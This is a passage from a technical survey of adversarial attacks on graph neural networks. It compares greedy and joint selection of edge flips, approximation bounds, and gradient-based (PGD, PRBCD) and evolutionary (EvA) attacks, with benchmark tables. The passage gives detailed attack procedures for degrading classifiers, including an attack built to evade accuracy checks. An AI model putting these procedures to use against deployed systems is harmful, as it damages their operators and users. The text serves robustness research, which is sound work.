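| Nettack | 8.0% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 19.5% |

The single ranking took 5 milliseconds per target and Nettack took 352. In theory, Nettack should find the same flips because its surrogate is also linear in the features. Its rule about which words look natural may explain part of the gap. Mafi and colleagues left attacks on edges as an open problem.

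### Overlap, rival classes and thresholds

Three simple examples show more general reasons why the best large attack may not contain the best small one, or why a greedy attacker may not find a good attack.

In the first example, a global attacker has three possible flips. Flip a makes the model misclassify nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5, flip b does the same to nodes 1, 2 and 3, and flip c to nodes 4, 5 and 6. The best single flip is a, which causes four errors. A greedy attacker then adds b or c, but either one adds only one new error, for a total of five. The best pair is b and c, which causes all six. The best chain starts with a and achieves 5/6, or 83%, of the possible damage at size two.

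The second example has one target but two rival classes, A and B. One link adds 4 to the score of class A, and another adds 1. Two other links each add 3 to the score of class B. The model changes its answer when either rival overtakes the true class, so the damage is the higher of the two totals. A greedy attacker first picks the best single link, which gives 4, and then adds the other A link for a total of 5, while the two B links together give 6.

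A greedy attacker can do much worse than this. Suppose ten available links each add 3 to class B, one adds 4 to class A, and many add 0.1 each to class A. After the greedy attacker takes the 4, adding a B link gains nothing, because 3 is less than 4. It therefore keeps adding weak A links and reaches 4.9 after ten steps, while ten B links would give 30. But a bad greedy result doesn't show that every chain is bad. An attacker who starts with the B links falls short of the best attack only at size one, with 3 instead of 4.

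The third problem is that labels change only at a threshold, so an attacker who counts only changed labels has nothing to guide the early flips, as the averaging example showed. With one target, strict nesting still holds trivially up to the smallest size that changes the label, because all smaller attacks tie for best.

With several targets, thresholds can also rule out a good chain. *Incremental Maximization via Continuization* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2023) gives an abstract example with three elements. Element a is worth 1, while b and c are each worth nothing alone but M together. In an attack, a might be a link that changes one node's label, and b and c two links that change the labels of M other nodes, but only together. A chain must start with a to achieve anything at size one, and it then achieves 1 instead of M at size two. If M is 100, the chain does only 1% of the possible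 damage at that size.

### Diminishing returns

A property called submodularity rules out the second and third examples. It says that a flip never adds more damage to a larger attack than to a smaller one inside it. If F(S) is the damage done by a set S, then for every set S inside a set T, and every flip e outside T,

F(S ∪ {e}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {e}) − F(T).

The overlap example is submodular. Any node still correctly classified after the larger attack was also correctly classified after the smaller one, so a flip can't cause more new misclassifications when added to the larger attack than when added to the smaller one. The rival-class example isn't submodular, because adding one B link after the strongest A link does no further damage, but adding a second B link then raises the damage from 4 to 6.

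The overlap example also shows that submodularity doesn't imply strict nesting. The converse is also false. If only two flips are possible, the best pair contains the best single flip, even if the two do damage only together.

Submodularity does limit how badly a greedy attack can do, as Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978. Their theorem also requires the damage to be monotone, meaning that extra flips never reduce it. The damage with no flips is zero.

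Let OPT be the damage of the best attack with k flips, and S the greedy attack so far. If the attacker added all k flips of the best attack to S, the damage would be at least OPT, because the damage is monotone. The k flips together would therefore add at least OPT − F(S). By submodularity, their separate gains add up to at least as much, so at least one of them gains

(OPT − F(S)) / k.

The greedy attacker picks the flip with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most

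(1 − 1/k)^k · OPT ≤ OPT/e ≈ 0.37 · OPT.

A greedy attack therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the possible damage. The guarantee is better for small attacks, at 75% for two flips, 70% for three and 67% for five. In the overlap example, the greedy attacker achieved 83%. Bienkowski and colleagues note that any method with a better general guarantee than 63% needs exponentially many evaluations.

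The guarantee changes with the strength of the interactions. Disser, Klimm and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental-Decremental Maximization*, describe a version with two measures. The curvature c is the largest share of its effect that a flip can lose when other flips are in place. The submodularity ratio γ (not the budget γ above) is 1 if returns always diminish, and falls towards 0 if a flip can become much more effective after others. A greedy attack then achieves at least

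(1 − e^(−cγ)) / c

of the possible damage. If flips never lose more than half their effect and returns always diminish, this is 79%. If they can lose all of it, and can also double in effect after other flips, it is 39%. In the rival-class example γ is 0, because a B link can go from no effect to some effect, and the guarantee disappears.

Some objectives guarantee a perfect chain, in which the best attack of each size contains the best smaller ones. The simplest are additive objectives, where every flip has a fixed effect. The same paper credits Paes Leme with a result that covers a wider class, called gross substitutes. For example, suppose the candidate links fall into groups of near-duplicates, and only the strongest link that the attacker adds from each group has an effect. These links interact, but the attacker can still rank the groups by their strongest link and add those links in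 order.

### The price of keeping a chain

The greedy guarantee also limits how much damage is lost by requiring each attack to contain the smaller ones, since greedy attacks form a chain. For monotone submodular damage, the best attack of any size does at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times as much damage as the greedy attack of that size. In June 2026, Bienkowski and colleagues proved that some chain always keeps this ratio to at most 1.373, so it achieves at least about 73% of the possible damage at every size.

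They also found a case in which no chain achieves more than 80% at every size. It corresponds to a global attack on 20 nodes, arranged in five rows of four. The attacker has seven flips. Five of them each make the model misclassify one row, and the other two each make it misclassify one column of five nodes:

| Flips | Best attack | Columns first | Rows first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
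| 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The best two flips are the two columns, and the best five are the rows. A chain that starts with both columns reaches only 16 nodes at size five, and any other chain reaches at most eight at size two. Every chain therefore falls to 80% of the optimum or less at some size.

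A test for strict nesting has to follow a single chain of attacks through all the sizes, because comparing only neighbouring sizes would miss this problem. At each size up to five, some best attack contains a best attack that is one flip smaller. But at size three, two different kinds of attack tie with 12 nodes. The two columns plus a row contain the best pair, while the best attack with four flips contains the three rows, so the steps don't form one chain.

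Clever-Greedy, the algorithm behind the 1.373 result, builds its chain in phases. It starts with a list of the best attack of every size. If the last phase aimed at the best attack of size j, the next phase aims at the larger size k with the highest value of

(OPT(k) − OPT(j)) / k,

where OPT(k) is now the damage of the best attack of size k. This is the improvement divided by the number of flips that the phase may need. The divisor is k instead of k − j because the best attack of size k may share no flips with the chain so far. The algorithm then adds the missing flips of that attack, most damaging first, before it starts the next phase.

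In the grid example, the first phase can target both columns, which gain five nodes per flip. The second phase then targets the five rows, because (20 − 10)/5 = 2 is higher than the value for any other size. This produces the columns-first chain in the table, and no chain has a better worst ratio.

Choosing several flips towards the same attack gives a better guarantee than choosing each flip separately. In the greedy proof with k = 4, each step leaves at most three quarters of the remaining gap, so two steps leave at most 56% of the original gap. Choosing two flips towards the same best attack can lower that bound to 50%.

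Clever-Greedy isn't a practical attack, because it needs the best attack of each size, and finding those is the problem that a greedy search avoids. An attacker with a fixed budget who already knew the best attack for that budget would use it. The result shows that a good chain exists but doesn't give a quick way to find it. For monotone submodular damage, the best worst-case ratio that a chain can guarantee lies between 1.25 and 1.373. Clever-Greedy can't lower the upper bound below 1.3724, because Bienkowski and colleagues also constructed a case in which its ratio reaches that value.

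### Weaker assumptions

Rival classes break submodularity, but they don't rule out every guarantee. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2018) introduced a weaker condition called accountability. Damage is accountable if every attack contains a flip whose removal loses at most an average share of the damage. In a five-flip attack, for example, removing at least one of the flips must lose no more than a fifth of the damage.

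The rival-class example meets this condition. If an attack contains links that support a losing rival, removing one of them does not weaken the attack. If all its links support the same rival, the weakest contributes at most an average share of the effect. The example with elements a, b and c fails the condition because removing either b or c from the pair eliminates the pair's entire effect.

For monotone accountable damage, some chain always has a ratio of at most 2.618 (one plus the golden ratio). Bernstein and colleagues build this chain from the best attacks of sizes 1, 3, 8, 21 and so on, each about 2.618 times as large as the last. They add each attack's flips in an order that gives at least a proportional share of its damage at every step. Like Clever-Greedy, this method requires finding the best attacks first.

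In their 2023 paper, Disser and colleagues proved that no chain can guarantee a ratio below 2.246 for this class, and they conjecture that the true limit is 2.618. They also showed that the hardest cases have a simple form: the elements fall into groups, and the value of a set is the highest total in any one group. The rival-class example has this structure, with one group per rival. But Bernstein and colleagues note that the constructions behind their own, slightly lower bound need ever more elements. Cora has only six rivals to any true class, so in the worst case a chain on its rival classes may lose much less than these bounds suggest.

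The table converts the ratios into shares of the possible damage:

| Type of damage | Greedy always achieves | Some chain always achieves | In some cases, no chain guarantees more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Monotone and submodular | 63% | 73% | 80% |
| Monotone and accountable | No guarantee | 38% | 45% |
| Submodular but not monotone | No guarantee | No guarantee | Close to 0% |

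The last row comes from the 2025 paper on incremental-decremental maximisation, which shows that the ratio has no upper limit if extra elements can reduce the value. Another class requires only that two attacks together never do more damage than the sum of what they do separately. For monotone damage of this kind, Bienkowski and colleagues cite a bound of 3.414, or 29%.

### Whether GNN losses meet the assumptions

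In general, the damage to a GNN is neither monotone nor submodular. A link to a node of the target's own class usually strengthens the correct prediction, so adding one can reduce the damage. The attacker can exclude such links, but a link that helps one attack may weaken another. Submodularity fails in an ordinary GCN when a hidden unit responds only after two links are in place, as in the earlier example.

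Some researchers assume submodularity anyway. Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *ATEX-CF*, look for the smallest set of edge changes that alters a prediction, in order to explain the prediction rather than attack the model. They assume diminishing returns because researchers often model influence on graphs that way, and conclude that the smallest set is unique. The conclusion doesn't follow. If any two of three identical links are enough to change the answer, there are three smallest sets, although the effects are additive. (Their method does include a rule for breaking ties.)

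Zhang and colleagues give an example elsewhere in the same paper that also conflicts with the assumption. In a sequence of three edits, the last two may have no effect without the first. If they do have an effect once the first is in place, they have increasing returns.

Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021) proved in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* that a related objective is neither monotone nor submodular. Their attacker doesn't know the model, so it tries to change which nodes lie within a few hops of the target. Returns can increase, for example, when a node is two hops from the target by two different routes. Cutting one route leaves the node two hops away, but cutting both moves it out of range. They concluded that the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to their problem, but their proof covers this substitute objective, not the loss of a trained GNN.

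Greedy search can still be useful without submodularity. *Measures and Optimization for Robustness and Vulnerability in Disconnected Networks* (2023) gives a greedy method with a provable guarantee for a network problem that is monotone but not submodular. For such a guarantee, an attacker on a GNN would similarly need a bound on how much the returns can increase.

Whether returns diminish can also depend on how the attacker measures damage. Suppose the true class starts with a probability of 99%, and each false link lowers its log-odds by 1.6, about as much as each link seemed to do for node 422:

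| Links | Log-odds | Probability of the true class | Drop from the last link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 | 99.0% | |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95.3% | 3.7 points |
| 2 | 1.4 | 80.2% | 15.0 points |
| 3 | −0.2 | 45.0% | 35.2 points |
| 4 | −1.8 | 14.2% | 30.8 points |

The links' effects are additive in log-odds, but in probability their returns increase for three steps and then diminish. The model's confidence on node 422 probably started below 50%, where returns diminish from the first link, so the attack would look submodular on the probability scale, unlike an attack on a target that the model classifies with high confidence.

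Strict nesting doesn't depend on whether damage is measured in log-odds or probability. The probability falls whenever the log-odds fall, so both scales rank attacks in the same order and have the same best attack of each size. The price of incrementality does depend on the scale, because it compares amounts of damage. A chain might achieve 90% of the largest possible drop in log-odds but a different share of the largest possible drop in probability.

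There are proofs that attacks on GNNs are submodular or that a greedy order is optimal, but they rely on further assumptions. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) proves that the expected error rate is submodular in a simplified model, given a condition on how easily nodes change class. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves, under two assumptions, that a greedy order is optimal for a global attack. In this order, the attacker targets correctly classified nodes one after another, starting with the smallest margin, until the budget runs out.

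The proof shows that replacing a node in a plan with one earlier in the order never makes the plan worse. Suppose the three most vulnerable nodes need one, two and four flips, and no flip helps against more than one of them. The attacker can misclassify one node with one flip, two with three and all three with seven, and each larger attack contains the smaller ones. If one flip could affect several nodes, as in the overlap example, this order might no longer be the best.

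## Choosing all the changes together

A greedy attack keeps every flip it makes, even if a later flip makes an earlier one useless. An attacker can avoid this by searching over whole sets of flips. One approach treats the flips as continuous quantities and adjusts them all at once, and another improves complete attacks by trial and error.

### The projected-gradient attack

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, gave every pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pair alone and 1 flips it. At values in between, the GCN runs on a graph with fractional edges. If the number is 0.3, for example, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge a weight of 0.7. The attack has four steps:

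1. Run the GCN on the weighted graph and compute the slope of the attacker's loss for every number.
2. Move all the numbers a small step in the direction that increases the damage, then cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
3. If the numbers now add up to more than the budget Δ, subtract the same amount μ from each before cutting off the ends. Choose μ so that the sum is exactly Δ. This is the projection.
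4. After many rounds, treat each number as a probability and draw 20 random sets of flips. Discard the sets that exceed the budget and use the most damaging of the rest.

Suppose the budget is two flips and four candidate flips have the values 1.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 after a gradient step. Subtracting 0.2 from each and limiting the results to between 0 and 1 gives 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 2. Each random draw then always includes the first flip, and includes the second with a probability of 70% and the third with a probability of 30%. About 21% of the draws contain all three flips, which is over the budget, so the attacker has to discard them.

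The earlier example with links a, b and c, where a is the best single link but b and c are the best pair, shows how this search can escape a bad first choice. One way to extend the damage to fractional links is

5a + 4b + 4c − 2ab − 2ac.

If each link starts at 2/3, the slope is 2.33 for a and 2.67 for b and c. The attack therefore moves weight from a to b and c. Each move widens the difference between the slopes, so the search ends with b and c at 1 and a at 0.

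The method doesn't help with links that work only together. In the earlier hidden-unit example, the output is max(0, z), z starts at −1.5, and each of two links raises z by 1. If both links start near 0, a small change to either leaves the output at 0, so both slopes are zero and the attack doesn't move toward adding either link.

Xu and colleagues compared their attack with a greedy gradient attack on a fixed GCN, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They tried two loss functions. Cross-entropy grows as the probability of the true class falls, while the margin loss stops rewarding the attacker once the model misclassifies a node by a set amount. The table gives the error rates:

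| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| Projected gradient, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Projected gradient, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

For models that retrain, the attack alternates between training the model and updating the flips. It raised the error rate on Cora to 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Metattack, but on Citeseer it fell just short of Metattack's 39.7%.

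*Everything Perturbed All at Once* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a faster poisoning attack that chooses its flips together. Metattack trains a new surrogate for every flip, whereas this attack keeps one trained surrogate and estimates the effect of poisoning by training it for one more step on the altered graph. It adjusts the weights of all possible edges, then samples flips from the result, so one run produces attacks for every budget. The paper reports nearly the same damage as attacks that choose one flip at a time, so choosing the flips together did little to strengthen the attack in this case. It did reduce the computing time to about a sixth and the memory to about an eleventh.

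### Which nodes are worth the budget

A global attacker has to divide the budget among many nodes. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues showed in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* that common loss functions do this badly. They proposed the tanh-margin loss, which is tanh(−margin) for each node. The table compares it with cross-entropy for a model with two classes. The slopes give the attacker's reward for a small reduction in a node's margin:

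| Margin of the node | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of tanh-margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

An attacker maximizing cross-entropy can increase it most by targeting nodes that the model already misclassifies, although further flips there don't lower the accuracy. The tanh-margin loss concentrates the attack on nodes near the decision boundary.

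A simpler remedy is to leave misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy. On Pubmed, this roughly doubled the accuracy drop caused by a greedy attack, but Geisler and colleagues found that it hardly helped the projected-gradient attack. Once the model misclassifies a node, the flips responsible stop gaining weight, while the projection keeps subtracting μ from their weights. The weights shrink until the model classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. A greedy attack avoids this because it never reverses a flip. The tanh-margin reduces the problem by still rewarding the attacker for pushing a node safely past the decision boundary.

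### Random blocks of edges

The projected-gradient attack stores a number for every pair of nodes, which limits it to small graphs. Ogbn-Arxiv, a citation network of about 169,000 papers, has 14 billion pairs. Geisler and colleagues therefore introduced projected randomized block coordinate descent (PRBCD), which works on a random block of pairs at a time.

PRBCD starts with all the numbers in the block at zero. In each round it takes a gradient step and projects the numbers back to within the budget. It then keeps the pairs with positive numbers and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the numbers are positive, it drops the lowest ones so that it can still replace half the block. After a set number of rounds it stops replacing pairs, fine-tunes the numbers and samples a discrete attack. The memory it needs on top of the model grows with the block size, not with the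 square of the number of nodes.

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used blocks of 3 million pairs and 400 rounds for Ogbn-Arxiv. Each block contains 0.02% of the graph's pairs, and all the blocks together cover at most about 8%, so PRBCD can miss most of the possible flips. Geisler and colleagues found that PRBCD did about as well as the full projected-gradient attack on small graphs over a wide range of block sizes, but that block size mattered more on larger graphs.

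*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used the method to attack a defended model on Ogbn-Arxiv without a surrogate, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) adapted it for poisoning. Gosch and colleagues' version, LRBCD, also limits how much each node's degree can grow. It goes through the flips from the highest number to the lowest and makes each one that keeps both nodes within their limits, until the budget runs out.

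Geisler and colleagues also built a greedy version, GR-BCD, which flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and keeps them. In one comparison, they planned each attack on an ordinary GCN, then applied the same flips to other models. PPRGo takes one weighted average over the most closely connected nodes instead of averaging layer by layer, and SVD-GCN first reduces the graph to its main patterns. The table gives the accuracy on Cora-ML after changes to 10% of the edges:

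| Model | No attack | Greedy | GR-BCD | Projected gradient | PRBCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7% | 64.1% | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.5% |
| PPRGo | 82.6% | 72.4% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 78.1% | 75.1% | 75.5% | 71.9% | 72.4% |

The greedy attacks damaged the GCN itself more, but the joint attacks transferred better to the other two models. Geisler and colleagues used the masked cross-entropy for the greedy attacks and the tanh-margin for the joint ones. Xu and colleagues' greedy attack was a variant of Metattack, which uses ordinary cross-entropy, so an unsuitable loss may partly explain its weaker result.

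PRBCD was slightly stronger than Nettack against single targets on Cora-ML. But Nettack uses a simplified surrogate to choose its flips, while PRBCD had access to the real model, so this doesn't show that choosing flips one at a time made Nettack weaker.

### Graph transformers

Gradient attacks need a model that can process fractional edges. Graph transformers, in which a node can use information from every other node directly, often can't, because many rely on whole numbers such as a node's degree or the number of hops between two nodes. For example, a model might learn one vector for nodes with three links and another for nodes with four, but it would have no vector for a node with 3.4 links.

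Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replaced such parts with continuous versions that give the same output on any ordinary graph. For a node with 3.4 links, they combine 60% of the vector for three links with 40% of the vector for four. For distances, they give an edge of weight w a length of 1/w. Suppose the attacker considers linking two nodes that are four hops apart. A new edge of weight 0.5 has a length of 2 and shortens the path, but one of weight 0.1 has a length of 10 and doesn't. Below a weight of 0.25, changing the weight doesn't affect the distance between the nodes, so the slope is zero and the attack has to rely on other parts of the model, such as the degrees.

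Foth and colleagues attacked five kinds of graph transformer. In the most extreme cases, injecting nodes halved the models' accuracy at classifying whole graphs, with changes to only 2% of the edges. Some transformers were more fragile than ordinary GNNs, but training them on attacked graphs made them much more robust.

### Evolving complete attacks

*EvA* presents an attack of the same name that uses no gradients. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues based it on a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selecting, combining and randomly changing them. Their usual settings work as follows:

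1. Create 1,024 random lists of flips, each as long as the budget allows. Every flip involves at least one of the nodes under attack.
2. Apply each list to the graph and measure the model's accuracy on those nodes. This is the list's fitness, and lower accuracy is better.
3. To choose a parent, draw two lists at random and take the better one.
4. Cut two parents at 30 random points and join pieces from both into a new list (crossover).
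5. Replace each flip in the new list with a probability of 1% (mutation). One end of the replacement must be a node under attack that the model still classifies correctly.
6. Keep the best lists, add the new ones and return to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

Crossover can combine flips that a greedy attacker would never choose in sequence. In the example with links a, b and c, a list containing b and a list containing c can produce a list with both, even if a does more damage alone. The mutation rule saves budget because a node that the model already misclassifies needs no more flips. Such a node can still serve as the other end of a flip, since it may help make the model misclassify its new neighbour.

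The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML, which was 81.1% before the attacks. The greedy column comes from a summary of the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, and apparently refers to GR-BCD:

| Budget | Greedy, in blocks | PRBCD | EvA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 2% | 75.1% | 73.2% | 69.0% |
| 5% | 66.8% | 66.5% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 42.0% |
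| 15% | 54.8% | 52.7% | 37.7% |

*EvA* did far more damage than either gradient attack. The greedy attack, which fixes its flips step by step, and PRBCD, which adjusts them together, stayed within about two points of each other, so most of EvA's lead over PRBCD must come from something other than choosing the flips together.

### Where EvA's advantage comes from

One difference is that EvA can use accuracy directly as its objective, while a gradient attack needs a smooth substitute. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the parts of EvA separately on Cora-ML with a budget of 10%. A basic genetic algorithm with cross-entropy as its fitness left the accuracy at 76.9%. Adding the mutation rule alone lowered it to 68.8%, using accuracy as the fitness alone lowered it to 48.3%, and doing both lowered it to 42.0%. The objective probably explains only part of EvA's lead over PRBCD, though, because PRBCD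 already uses the tanh-margin, which is a much better guide than cross-entropy, and EvA did nearly as well with a margin-based fitness as with accuracy.

The attacks also differ in computing effort. With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 512,000 altered graphs, while PRBCD takes about 600 gradient steps. EvA improved with larger populations and more rounds, but larger blocks and more rounds barely helped PRBCD, so extra time alone wouldn't have let PRBCD match EvA. An attacker who pays for each query could hardly use EvA in this form. By comparison, GRABNEL's main budget for an average protein graph was 1,800 queries.

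A rough calculation suggests that much of EvA's gain comes from dividing the budget well among the nodes. The test covered 281 nodes, and the budget was a share of the edges attached to them, so 10% allowed roughly 150 flips. With these flips, EvA caused about 110 new errors (1.4 flips per error) and PRBCD about 63 (2.4 flips per error). At EvA's rate, many nodes must have needed only one flip or shared a flip with another node, so combinations of several flips against one node can't have contributed much.

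Both attacks used most of their flips on nodes with few links, but EvA used more than PRBCD on nodes with many links or large margins. EvA may have had more flips left for these difficult nodes because it needed fewer for the easy ones. If so, the difference is a result of EvA's efficiency rather than its cause, and it doesn't conflict with the proof by Geisler and colleagues that a global attacker should start with the smallest margins.

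The size of the advantage depends on the test. In the main experiments, the GCN trained on only part of the graph. When it trained on the whole clean graph instead, EvA, PRBCD and a third attack ended within about two points of one another at budgets of 15% and 20%. A version of EvA with a limit on each node's degree had mixed results against LRBCD. At a budget of 15%, it reduced the GCN's accuracy more than LRBCD did on Cora-ML (to 54.2%, compared with 60.1%) but less on Pubmed (to 61.0%, compared with 56.8%).

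Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran a new search for each budget and didn't report how many flips the resulting attacks shared. Comparing the 5% and 10% attacks could test for partial nesting, but it would require several runs per budget, because the best attacks from two runs at the same budget may also differ by chance.

Attackers can also use gradient-free search for goals other than misclassification. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked conformal prediction, a method that gives each node a set of possible classes and guarantees that the set contains the true class with, say, 90% probability. By changing edges, they made the sets miss the true class more often than the guarantee allows. They also reduced the number of nodes with a robustness certificate without changing the certified model's accuracy, so checking accuracy on labelled nodes wouldn't have revealed the attack.

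*GraphTextack* (Ma, Trivedi and Koutra, 2026) applies evolutionary search to node injection against GNNs that use large language models to process text. Its fitness function combines damage to individual predictions with influence on the whole graph. On five datasets, the attack did significantly more damage than 12 other attacks.

### Pairs of flips at one target

Accuracy is a poor fitness measure for a single target, because every attack that fails to change the label gets the same score. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used the tanh-margin instead and attacked nodes in Cora-ML one at a time, with up to ten flips each. PRBCD did better with one flip and EvA with two or more. With ten flips, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

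EvA's weaker result with one flip shows that random search can miss good attacks even when an attacker could try all 2,809 possible flips at the target. The comparison didn't include a greedy attack with exact scores, so it doesn't show how much less damage an attacker does by choosing flips one at a time instead of all together.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain the result by saying that a greedy approach can find the best attack for budgets of up to two flips. This is true for one flip but not for two, as the earlier examples with links a, b and c and candidates X, Y and Z show.

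Trying every pair of flips would also measure how much damage greedy search misses, and it is feasible for a few dozen targets. One target in Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs, about as many graphs as EvA evaluates in eight runs. Three flips would require 3.7 billion graphs, or about 7,200 runs. None of the studies of PRBCD and EvA ran such a test, and Geisler and colleagues note that their attacks are not guaranteed to come close to the optimum.

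Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for interactions between flips. They drew random pairs of flips that share a node and compared the effect of each flip alone with the effect of both. For each node in Cora-ML, they found several pairs whose joint effect had the opposite sign to the separate effects. For instance, each flip alone might lower the loss while both together raise it. They didn't report what share of pairs behaves this way, and with millions of pairs per node, it could be tiny.

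Such reversals also occur in the one-layer GCN, where the best attacks by adding links always form a chain. Take a target with one link and a score of 0 from its own features. Its neighbour contributes 1 to the sum in the earlier formula for the margin, and each of two possible new neighbours would contribute 0.215:

| Links added | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/√2 | 0.707 |
| One | 1.215/√3 | 0.701 |
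| Both | 1.43/√4 | 0.715 |

Each link alone lowers the margin because the new neighbour dilutes the old one by more than it contributes, but the two links together raise it. This reversal does not affect the strongest attacks, because an attacker with a better candidate would use neither link. A greedy attacker loses more by missing pairs that are useless or counterproductive alone but very damaging together. To show that such pairs matter, researchers would have to find them among the strongest attacks, not just among random pairs.

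### Attacking groups of targets in turn

On large graphs, a search over all the flips together can do much worse than one that works in stages. For Ogbn-Arxiv, Akhondzadeh and colleagues divided the nodes under attack into 98 groups of 500. They gave each group a share of the budget in proportion to its edges, ran EvA on the first group, then used the altered graph as the starting point for the next. The table gives the accuracy, which was 70.5% before the attack:

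| Budget | All targets at once | Groups in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 61.1% |
| 2% | 66.8% | 56.3% |
| 5% | 65.2% | 51.6% |
| 10% | 63.5% | 47.6% |

A joint search can in principle find every attack that the staged search finds, but its attack with a budget of 10% did less damage than the staged attack with 1%. The staged attack would have fit within the larger budget, so the joint search missed a stronger attack it could have found.

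The joint search probably struggles because EvA gives each list of flips a single score. With about 49,000 nodes under attack, a flip that changes one prediction changes the accuracy by 0.002 percentage points, and the effects of thousands of other flips easily hide it. In a group of 500 nodes, the same flip changes the accuracy by 0.2 points. The staged search also had 300 rounds for each group, or 29,400 in total, so it probably evaluated far more graphs than the joint search.

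The benefit of splitting the targets depends on the size of the graph. Splitting didn't help EvA on Cora-ML. On the larger Ogbn-Arxiv, EvA without splitting lost to PRBCD at a budget of 1%, reducing accuracy to 66.9% compared with PRBCD's 66.3%. Splitting also made PRBCD considerably stronger on that graph. The 2026 version of *EvA* likewise reports that splitting improves both EvA and existing gradient-based attacks.

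The staged attacks form a chain, since the attack after each group contains all the earlier flips. But each stage also adds new targets, and EvA still chooses the flips within each group together. After 49 groups, for example, the attack has used about half its budget on half the targets. The best attack of that size on all the targets might concentrate on the most vulnerable nodes in every group and share few flips with the staged attack.

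## Ideas from network robustness in attacks on graph neural networks

An attacker who can't see a model's weights or predictions has to use the graph alone to choose what to change. Network scientists have many methods for this because they have long studied which nodes and links matter most to a network. Several of these methods now appear in attacks on GNNs, but some transfer much better than others.

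### Choosing nodes by random walks

*Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) studies an attacker who controls a few ordinary accounts on a social network. The attacker can change the features of 1% of the nodes but can't change any links. The attacker also can't choose the 10% of nodes with the most links, which represent celebrities. Every chosen node gets the same small change to 2% of its features, so the attacker only has to choose the nodes.

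They based this choice on random walks. A walker starts at node j, and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with the same probability for each option. Let [M^L]_ji be the probability that the walker is at node i after L steps. In a GCN with L layers that takes plain averages, this is also the weight of i's features in the output for j, provided that the nonlinear functions let every path through with the same probability. The importance of node i is its total weight in all the outputs:

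I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_ji.

For three nodes in a line and one step, the middle node scores 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.33, and each end node scores 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83.

RWCS (random walk column sum) picks the nodes with the highest scores on a measure that closely resembles PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. When Ma and colleagues increased the size of the feature changes, the loss kept rising under RWCS, but the accuracy soon stopped falling. Nodes with high scores may influence the same parts of the graph, and an attacker gains nothing by making the model misclassify the same node twice.

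GC-RWCS corrects for this overlap. For each node, it lists the 30 nodes that influence that node most. The attacker picks the node that appears on the most lists, discards those lists, rules out the chosen node's direct neighbours and repeats. Network dismantling has the same distinction between static scores and scores recalculated after each removal.

The table gives the accuracy of a two-layer GCN and a seven-layer JK-Net, a model that combines the outputs of all its layers:

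| Node choice | GCN, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, Pubmed | JK-Net, Cora | JK-Net, Citeseer | JK-Net, Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6% | 75.1% | 85.7% | 86.2% | 72.9% | 85.8% |
| Random | 81.3% | 71.3% | 82.0% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Most links | 78.2% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 60.7% | 52.5% | 63.4% |
| RWCS | 79.5% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 71.2% | 60.8% | 70.7% |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 52.7% | 46.6% | 62.1% |

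GC-RWCS did the most damage in five of the six columns, but choosing the permitted nodes with the most links did almost as much on the GCN. RWCS did less damage to the JK-Net on Cora than choosing nodes at random, although its score is a good guide to the loss. The attacks probably damaged the JK-Net more than the GCN because the JK-Net's extra layers carry each feature change further.

The attacker in these tests had some information about the model. Ma and colleagues used the model's own gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to change and in which direction. These gradients stood in for an attacker's knowledge of the subject.

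### Misclassification as a threshold

GC-RWCS relies on rules of thumb. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma, Deng and Mei replaced them with a model from research on how ideas spread. In a linear threshold model, a person adopts an idea once the friends who have already adopted it have enough combined influence. In the version for GNNs, the attacker changes the features of a set of nodes S, and the model misclassifies node j if

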